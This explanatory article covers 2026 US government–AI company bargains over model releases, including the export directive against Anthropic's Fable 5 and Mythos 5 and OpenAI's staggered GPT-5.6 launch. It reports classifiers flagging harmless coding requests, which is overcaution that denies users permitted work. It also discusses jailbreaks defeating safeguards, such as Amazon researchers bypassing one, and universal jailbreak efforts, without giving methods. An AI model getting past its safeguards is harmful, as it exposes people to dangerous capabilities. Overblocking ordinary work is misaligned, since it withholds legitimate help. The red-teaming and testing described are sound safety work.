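# Informal bargains between governments and AI companies over permission to release models

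## What do governments and AI companies exchange in these bargains?

In an informal bargain over an AI model, a government eases a restriction or allows a release, and a company cooperates on safety in return. The two sides negotiate the terms, which no statute or published rule sets. Such bargains became prominent in the United States in 2026. Federal law did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but the government had other powers over the companies. In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. The law firm Mayer Brown reported in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had authorised a release to specific trusted partners by the end of the month.

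These bargains concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, so the category changes as models improve. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of voluntary commitments by AI companies, applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and their contemporaries. By the spring of 2026, officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* (2026).

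Developers use safeguards to stop such models from helping with harmful requests. One safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past the safeguards.

### What each side can offer

Companies offer safety cooperation, usually centered on pre-deployment testing, in which evaluators examine a model's capabilities and safeguards before general release. Evaluators learn most from a version without safeguards, because it shows what someone could do with the model after bypassing them. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), an announcement by NIST, the federal standards agency. A company can also share information about misuse, strengthen its safeguards, or agree to a staged release,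 in which a small group of trusted partners receives the model before the public. An operator of hospital or bank networks, for example, can use the early access to find and fix its own weak points before attackers have the same tool.

This cooperation has drawbacks for developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) concede in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a developer that waits for testers releases its model later than one that does not, but they think the delay is worth it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned its clients that early access also exposes intellectual property, and that the terms that would protect it were still open to negotiation.

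The most concrete thing a government can offer is to lift or relax an export control. Officials can also choose not to object to a release. In July 2026 the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Not objecting lets a release go ahead but gives the company nothing it could later show as a permit. Where a rule already applies, officials can enforce it lightly.

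Procurement may be governments' broadest source of leverage. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) describes two ways an agency can reward cooperation when it buys AI. It can allow only companies that take part in government testing to compete, or it can score participants' bids higher. She expects the higher scores to matter more at first, because they change companies' behaviour before anyone announces a requirement.

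Officials can also threaten companies by withholding any of these favours. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic led the government to label the company a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but Tillipman observes that by then every other frontier developer had seen what could happen if it defied the government.

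### Why using a model can count as an export

An export control is a legal power to require a licence before an item or technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Under the American regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exists because an engineer who learns a controlled process in California can take that knowledge home without shipping anything. It does not apply to naturalised US citizens or US permanent residents, as the bureau explains in its guidance, *Deemed exports*.

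Export controls apply most clearly to an AI company's model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so giving them to an employee on a temporary visa is probably a release of technology. Ordinary customers are a harder case because the weights never leave the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

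Two arguments support the government's side. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to build, say, equipment for cyberattacks. A rival can also ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the replies, a practice called distillation, so that over time access resembles a transfer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the second argument weak because the regulation exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should hardly make chat access one. No court had settled the question when the Commerce Department acted in June.

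The US Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and without public consultation. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters suit bargaining because the same officials who imposed a requirement on a single firm can relax it for that firm, on conditions that nobody else sees.

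### From pledge to licence

Arrangements between governments and AI companies range from loose to strict. The loosest is the pure pledge, which a company makes without the threat of any particular restriction. In a bargain under threat, the company cooperates to escape a measure that the government has imposed or could impose. Some statutes let an authority accept a company's undertaking in place of a prohibition, and a breach then has legal consequences. The strictest arrangement is the formal licence. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) calls this approval regulation, a licensing and certification framework under which a product needs clearance.

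Four questions help tell them apart. Has the government published the standard that a model must meet? Does anyone have a duty that a court would enforce? Must officials state their reasons? Can the company, or someone else with a stake, ask an independent body to review the decision? The typical answers are below.

| Arrangement | Published standard | Enforceable duty | Stated reasons | Right of review |
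|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pledge | Only the text of the pledge | None | No decision to explain | No decision to review |
| Bargain under threat | None, or a secret one | None in the bargain, though the threatened measure may bind | At officials' discretion | At most, of the threatened measure |
| Undertaking under a statute | The statute's general grounds | Yes, on the company | Depends on the statute | Usually, in court |
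| Formal licence | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |

Real cases fit more than one row. An export licence looks formal because it rests on a statute, but the letter to Anthropic did not explain which military uses the models made possible, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. Export control law also did not specify what a company must do to its safeguards before the department would relent. The case belongs among informal bargains because the terms were open to negotiation, even though the power was statutory.

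Critics use the term de facto licensing when companies need government approval in practice although no law requires it. By late summer 2026, critics on both sides of American politics were making this charge. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the administration's arrangement as the equivalent of a licensing regime and urged Congress to act. The libertarian Cato Institute called it "a licensing system in disguise" and considered it worse than an open one because a company cannot trace or dispute an informal decision. The two disagree about how much government oversight AI needs, but they make nearly the same complaint about this arrangement, based on the last two columns of the table.

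### Testing before release, 2023 to May 2026

Government testing of unreleased models grew out of the White House commitments of July 2023. Companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, for all major public releases of models within scope, but the promise did not mention a government tester. The testing was to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to copy itself. Companies would also work toward sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. Most of the companies already tested their own models. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (2023), the change was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test models before release.

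Officials called the commitments a "bridge to regulation", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* (KSL, 2023) reports that Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, acknowledged that there was no defined recourse against a company that fell short, though he promised to use every federal lever.

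The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023, before any such regulation existed. In August 2024, the institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024) that the institute would receive major new models both before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. They still turned a general promise to give outsiders access into a working relationship with one public office.

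The relationship survived a change of government. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the new name as a break with using national security as a pretext for regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026), the core work stayed much the same, and CAISI continued to evaluate frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

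On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's July 2025 AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST, the agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government could take part.

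None of these agreements by itself set conditions for releasing a model. Companies could withdraw at any time, and CAISI had no authority to delay or block a model, as The Next Web emphasised. A developer that discovered a dangerous capability could lawfully release the model without submitting it. On the scale above, the agreements are pledges, though unusually practical ones.

The Next Web suggests that the five competitors signed testing agreements to protect themselves from something harsher, given the draft bills in Congress and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. That explanation fits the three companies that joined in May 2026 better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been submitting models since 2024, before the Pentagon dispute. The timing does suggest pressure, since the announcement came one day after reports that the White House was considering advance clearance of new models.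 The White House had also already opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to more organisations, which directly concerned a model's release but happened outside the testing agreements.

### The June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which brought the intelligence services into the process. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, determines which models are covered after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. NIST, the home of CAISI, has a consultative role in designing the process but does not take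 part in designating models.

Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and the public cannot comment on them, as Ropes & Gray pointed out. Tillipman adds that the NSA director can designate a model even if its developer has not asked. She regards the designation as a risk label that buyers should not mistake for an endorsement.

The agencies also had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that would receive it early. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer planned to release the model "to other trusted partners".

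The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often said public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 September, the government's access could begin on 2 August. The public might get the model in October, the following year, or never, since the order sets no timetable for public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) noted this gap and the lack of any definition of a trusted partner. It concluded that the government and a few favoured firms could keep a model among themselves indefinitely. The order permits this but does not require it, and a developer that wants to sell its model widely has an obvious reason to resist.

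An earlier draft of the order gave the government access for up to 90 days, longer than the final version. Trump was due to sign that draft in front of technology executives on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had telephoned that morning, worried that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* (Gizmodo, 2026) described the period as 90 days before "wider release", but the clause quoted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) ends the period at release to other trusted partners, as the final order does. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Its managing director thought Sacks had won a delay but failed in his larger aim, since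 "practically the same document" became policy.

The framework in the order is very informal when measured against the four questions. The standard is secret, and participation is voluntary. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

Under section 3(c) of the order, which was meant to answer fears of licensing, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause only withholds a new power, so it is narrower than the explicit ban on anything like a drug regulator for AI that Lennett took it to be. Just Security argued that the president could not have created such a power by order alone anyway, because a licensing system needs a basis in statute. Section 5(a) preserves every authority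 that agencies already hold by law, including export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

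## How did Anthropic get Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back on the market?

The US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 and withdrew it on 30 June. Between those dates, Anthropic retrained a safeguard and promised to cooperate more closely with the government on these and later models. This is the clearest of the American bargains because both sides described the exchange in writing. Their accounts differ, however, and officials never explained which part of the exchange changed their minds.

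### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the June order. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale. Its classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic had been giving selected organisations its strongest models for defensive work since April.

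The government knew about the release in advance. In the weeks before it, US officials, UK AISI (the British government's AI testing body) and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It is less clear whether officials consented to the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. In either case, Anthropic had no document it could hold officials to.

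Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor, partly because of Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon and partly because of a disagreement over who could use the earlier Mythos model. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive that model, many of them abroad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecom company when the government asked, according to a source close to the firm, but the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

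The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

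On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received the June directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

Lutnick required an individual licence, "until further notice", before either model could go to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Mayer Brown read this as covering Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but gave no supporting facts. Lawyers disputed whether export control law extended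 to these restrictions.

The directive restricted access only for foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models worldwide, including for American customers, while its other models stayed available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

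### From shutdown to return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day from then on, first online and then in Washington. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can currently build such safeguards. By 16 June the talks had reached an impasse.

Two days later, on 18 June, Anthropic sent Lutnick a proposal pledging closer cooperation and quick action on security risks, according to a news flash from GMT8 Press (2026). The same day, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They wanted answers by 26 June.

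On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and removed part of the restriction. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and he did not mention Fable 5.

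Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards and the Amazon report concerned Fable 5. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. They could check Mythos 5's list of banks and utilities name by name, whereas anyone could use Fable 5, so its safety depended on its classifiers.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not immediately return to all its former users. Anthropic's account of the settlement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says the company was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing members, at home and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give them access, so the bargain affected its conduct even after the controls had ended.

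### What each side gave

| The Commerce Department | Anthropic |
|---|---|
| 26 June: removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at listed US organisations | Agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for the two models |
| 30 June: removed the licence requirement for both models everywhere | Retrained a safeguard on Fable 5 |
| | Promised early government access to new models and their safeguards |
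| | Promised rapid reporting of jailbreaks and misuse |
| | Promised staff and computing power for joint research |
| | Promised to work on a common industry standard |

By 1 July, Anthropic had fully delivered only one item in the right-hand column, the retrained safeguard. This new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but that figure does not show how well it would block techniques that nobody has found yet.

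The improvement also inconvenienced users. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless as well as dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attackers who disguise their requests, but it also blocks more programmers doing ordinary work. Fable 5 already had a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. The new classifier flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, complained in a blog post on 2 July that the restored model was still slowing down defenders.

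Most of what Anthropic promised about early access was already its practice. By September 2025 it was giving CAISI and UK AISI access to its systems at various stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The US government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic's new commitment was to assign technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators. Anthropic called the access "expanded" but did not say by how many days, who would decide whether a model was advanced enough to qualify, or what would happen if the evaluators objected to a release.

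The two sides described Anthropic's reporting duty differently. Lutnick's letter of 30 June said Anthropic had agreed "to inform the US government of any malicious activity", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic promised to notify officials of "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns". Lutnick's version is much broader for a company with hundreds of millions of users, because it would cover a single request for Claude to write a fraudulent email, which Anthropic would hardly count as a significant pattern. Some of Anthropic's other offers were specific and new, including showing officials its threat intelligence reports before publication and joining a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for.

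Anthropic also promised dedicated research teams and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. Because computing power is expensive, the allocation could be the most valuable part of the deal for a small testing office, but the company didn't say how large it would be. Reporters who saw the Commerce letters quoted nothing about research or computing power. If the letters contain no such term, the department would have difficulty treating a small allocation as a breach.

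Lutnick's letters contain a commitment missing from Anthropic's list. On 26 June he wrote that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without elaborating, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Four days later he applied the same phrase to "future models" as well. Anthropic's list offers officials a chance to test new models before a broad release but no say over the release itself. Lutnick's phrase could mean only regular meetings, or it could give the department a voice in when every later Claude model comes out. The second reading fits better with his post on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Yet the June order, signed four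 weeks earlier, disclaimed any mandatory preclearance of new models.

The penalty clause also changed between the letters. On 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement "should circumstances change". On 30 June he added a second ground, "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The addition made Anthropic's commitments conditions, though they remained vague. The department could respond to a breach with the same measure that had taken both models offline, and it would decide for itself whether one had occurred.

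Anthropic's fourth promise, a common industry standard, addressed a gap that the June events had exposed. The government had tested Fable 5 before launch and still had no agreed way to judge a flaw that came to light two days afterwards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
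- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

A high score would call for an immediate response, and a low one for routine repair. By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first two criteria. Officials might not have agreed, but with a shared scale both sides would have known what they were arguing about. The scale's weakness is that the developers writing it are the ones who would have to withdraw a model after a high score. Anthropic described the planned standard as voluntary, but also called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

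### How dangerous was the flaw?

Officials complained about Anthropic's conduct as much as about its model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the government's first concerns. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test case for the June order. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

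People close to Anthropic denied this. They said the first call contained no details, only a demand to take the model down, and the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be roughly accurate. Anthropic had examined the finding and thought it trivial, but officials had just heard from six companies that it was serious, so a confident technical answer could easily have sounded dismissive to them.

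The two sides also disagreed about what the workaround exposed. Fox Business reported that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic maintained that it exposed no ability unique to Mythos. To check, the company gave other models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

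This comparison matters because the harm from a failed safeguard depends on what it gives attackers beyond the tools they already have. If a Chinese model gives the same results, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners does little to stop Chinese military intelligence from getting them. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The tests covered only the results in one report, so they do not show how much further a skilled attacker could have taken the technique. Anthropic's first public account, on 12 June, was also incomplete. It described a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities but left out the exploit code that Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June.

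Some outside experts took Anthropic's side. Moussouris, who had read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government seemed to have reacted far more strongly than the findings warranted. More than 100 cyber and technology policy experts eventually signed an open letter arguing that the two models' value to defenders outweighed the risk of a jailbreak, according to Fortune (2026). The signatures show that doubts about the directive were widespread in the profession, but they don't establish what the Amazon researchers found.

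Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that issued the directive, so its praise for the old safeguards is awkward for Lutnick. If the old safeguards were that strong, they were a poor reason for withdrawing the model worldwide. However, the wording is Anthropic's, and safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one dangerous flaw.

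The government's general worry had better support than its case against this particular flaw. Security researchers most fear a universal jailbreak, which switches off a model's safeguards across a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one in brief testing, and it expected someone to succeed eventually. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if the safeguards are easy to jailbreak, Fable 5 could pose the kind of foreseeable risk that would prompt governments to act against other technologies. On that reasoning, an official who hears of one flaw two days after launch has grounds to ask for a pause while testers look for others.

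This argument supports a short pause better than an open-ended licence requirement for a single company. An administration official defended targeting only one company by telling Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. But on that reasoning, the danger is the model's underlying ability, which the new classifier did not reduce.

### Why did the government change course?

Officials gave several reasons for the directive, and each implies a different condition for lifting it. If the reason was the flaw in the safeguard, the new classifier would have met the condition. The timing fits for Fable 5, which returned once Anthropic had retrained the safeguard. But the new classifier does not explain the return of Mythos 5, which never had that safeguard.

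If the problem was diversion to foreign military intelligence, one would expect a new barrier between foreign users and the models. The annex provided one for Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. The classifier may have reduced what a hostile user could get from the model, but nobody reported new checks on who the users were.

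On the day of the directive, an official gave another explanation, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could happen within a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The restriction lasted about that long. If the government's security work was the real reason, Anthropic's concessions may have made little difference to when the restriction ended.

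The promises probably helped, since Lutnick cited them in both letters and made them a condition in the second. But if the report of the 18 June proposal is right, Anthropic had offered closer cooperation eight days before officials eased any restrictions. Either the offer was not enough by itself or the two sides needed that time to agree on details. The choice of negotiators may also have helped. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role that reduced friction.

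Both sides also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the safeguard. Political pressure on the administration grew over the same days. Security experts, members of Congress and allied governments objected to the directive or demanded an explanation, and a customer of Anthropic sued. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that an open feud with the administration could interfere with the share sale.

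The public record does not show whether the technical fix, the promises or the pressure led to the reversal. All three came before it, and Lutnick's phrases about "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards" are compatible with any of them. The answer matters to other developers. If the classifier was decisive, a company in the same position should fix the flaw quickly. If the promises were, it should offer them before launch, and if pressure was, it should recruit allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. CAISI's test results and Anthropic's proposal of 18 June would give other companies a much clearer idea of what the government required.

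## How did one-off deals become a standing arrangement in the United States?

While Anthropic was negotiating the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, although no legal order required it to. In August officials finalised a general framework for reviewing such models. In September six companies signed a pledge about how they would control their own models.

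### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which relied on one source. Officials had acted against Anthropic's models after their launch, but Axios described the OpenAI request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

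For about a month, OpenAI had been showing the government what GPT-5.6 could do, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it still did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

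On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of the model to about 20 companies. The limit applied to all three versions, including the flagship, Sol, and the cheapest and fastest, Luna.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. Axios wrote that the government had approved the participants. OpenAI's blog post referred more mildly to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. Sharing the names would amount to seeking approval if OpenAI would drop any customer that officials objected to.

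OpenAI could cite its own tests to argue for a quicker launch. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, Sol did not reach the "critical" level for cyber risk. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had also spent 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on automated attacks against its own system, and it planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general launch. Those two weeks nearly match the length of the preview, so the request may have delayed the launch less than it appears.

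CAISI's technical staff tested GPT-5.6 directly during the preview while OpenAI kept engineers in Washington, according to the news site AlgeriaTech, which was relaying The Next Web's reporting. The June order had not given CAISI a role of its own, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. But the process the order called for did not exist yet, and CAISI already had a testing agreement with OpenAI.

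### Did the government give permission?

On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI put all three versions on general release, as it had announced two days earlier. Many news outlets treated the release as government-approved. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* called it the first release of a frontier model that had to wait for government approval. However, Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* traced the reported approval to an Axios report citing one person familiar with the process, and noted that US authorities had not publicly confirmed it.

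A White House official then denied that companies needed the government's permission to release models, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

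This was legally correct, since OpenAI could have sold GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any rule. But it left out that two White House offices had asked for the limit and that officials had commented on the names of customers. When the preview began, OpenAI said the government supported a broader launch "barring any concerns in the additional testing period", which implies that a concern could have delayed it.

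The White House also had reasons to avoid the word "approval". The word would have seemed inconsistent with the June order, which disclaimed any preclearance requirement, and it would have associated the government with whatever GPT-5.6 did afterwards. Lutnick had been less careful a week earlier, when he wrote publicly about approving Fable 5.

OpenAI cooperated but publicly criticized the arrangement. In a blog post, it said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer networks. Altman told employees much the same in a memo. OpenAI objected mainly to officials clearing customers one by one under unwritten rules, not to all government review. In the same post, the company said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process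 for future model releases".

### When a request works like an order

A company can turn down a request without breaking the law, whereas defying an export control order risks prosecution. If the company refuses, officials who want to go further must find a power that lets them. An order also gives the company a document and a legal basis to contest in court, but a company that agrees to a request has much less to complain about, because on paper it made its own choice.

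That difference shrinks when both sides expect an order to follow a refusal. Anthropic had received the June directive within hours of declining to withdraw Fable 5. Its two models were still offline when the White House approached OpenAI, so OpenAI could take export controls into account without anyone mentioning them.

The evidence that the directive changed OpenAI's decision is circumstantial. OpenAI describes its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, and Axios' source says the company was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic shut off its models. The industry was under pressure even earlier. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported in early May that the leading developers saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and now a critic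 of it, says the country's "informal" licensing regime began when Mythos arrived, before the directive.

Before 12 June, developers could only guess what a more draconian step might be. The directive probably made the threat specific by showing them that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an afternoon and keep it off for weeks. OpenAI also accepted limits on its best model while Anthropic's best models were unavailable and their customers might have switched. That gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to refuse the limits, which suggests it did not feel free to do so.

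### The pressure on Meta

By June, Meta stood out for not having a testing agreement with CAISI. On 24 June, the day Altman spoke to Lutnick, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was publicly calling on Meta to submit its models for review, as its competitors did.

Officials had asked OpenAI to limit one particular model, but they asked Meta to join a programme, and they did so publicly. The first company to join a voluntary programme can present this as leadership. A public request is more awkward for a company whose main competitors have all signed, because customers and members of Congress may ask what it is hiding. Meta had also just seen the government cut off a competitor's models, which added to the pressure.

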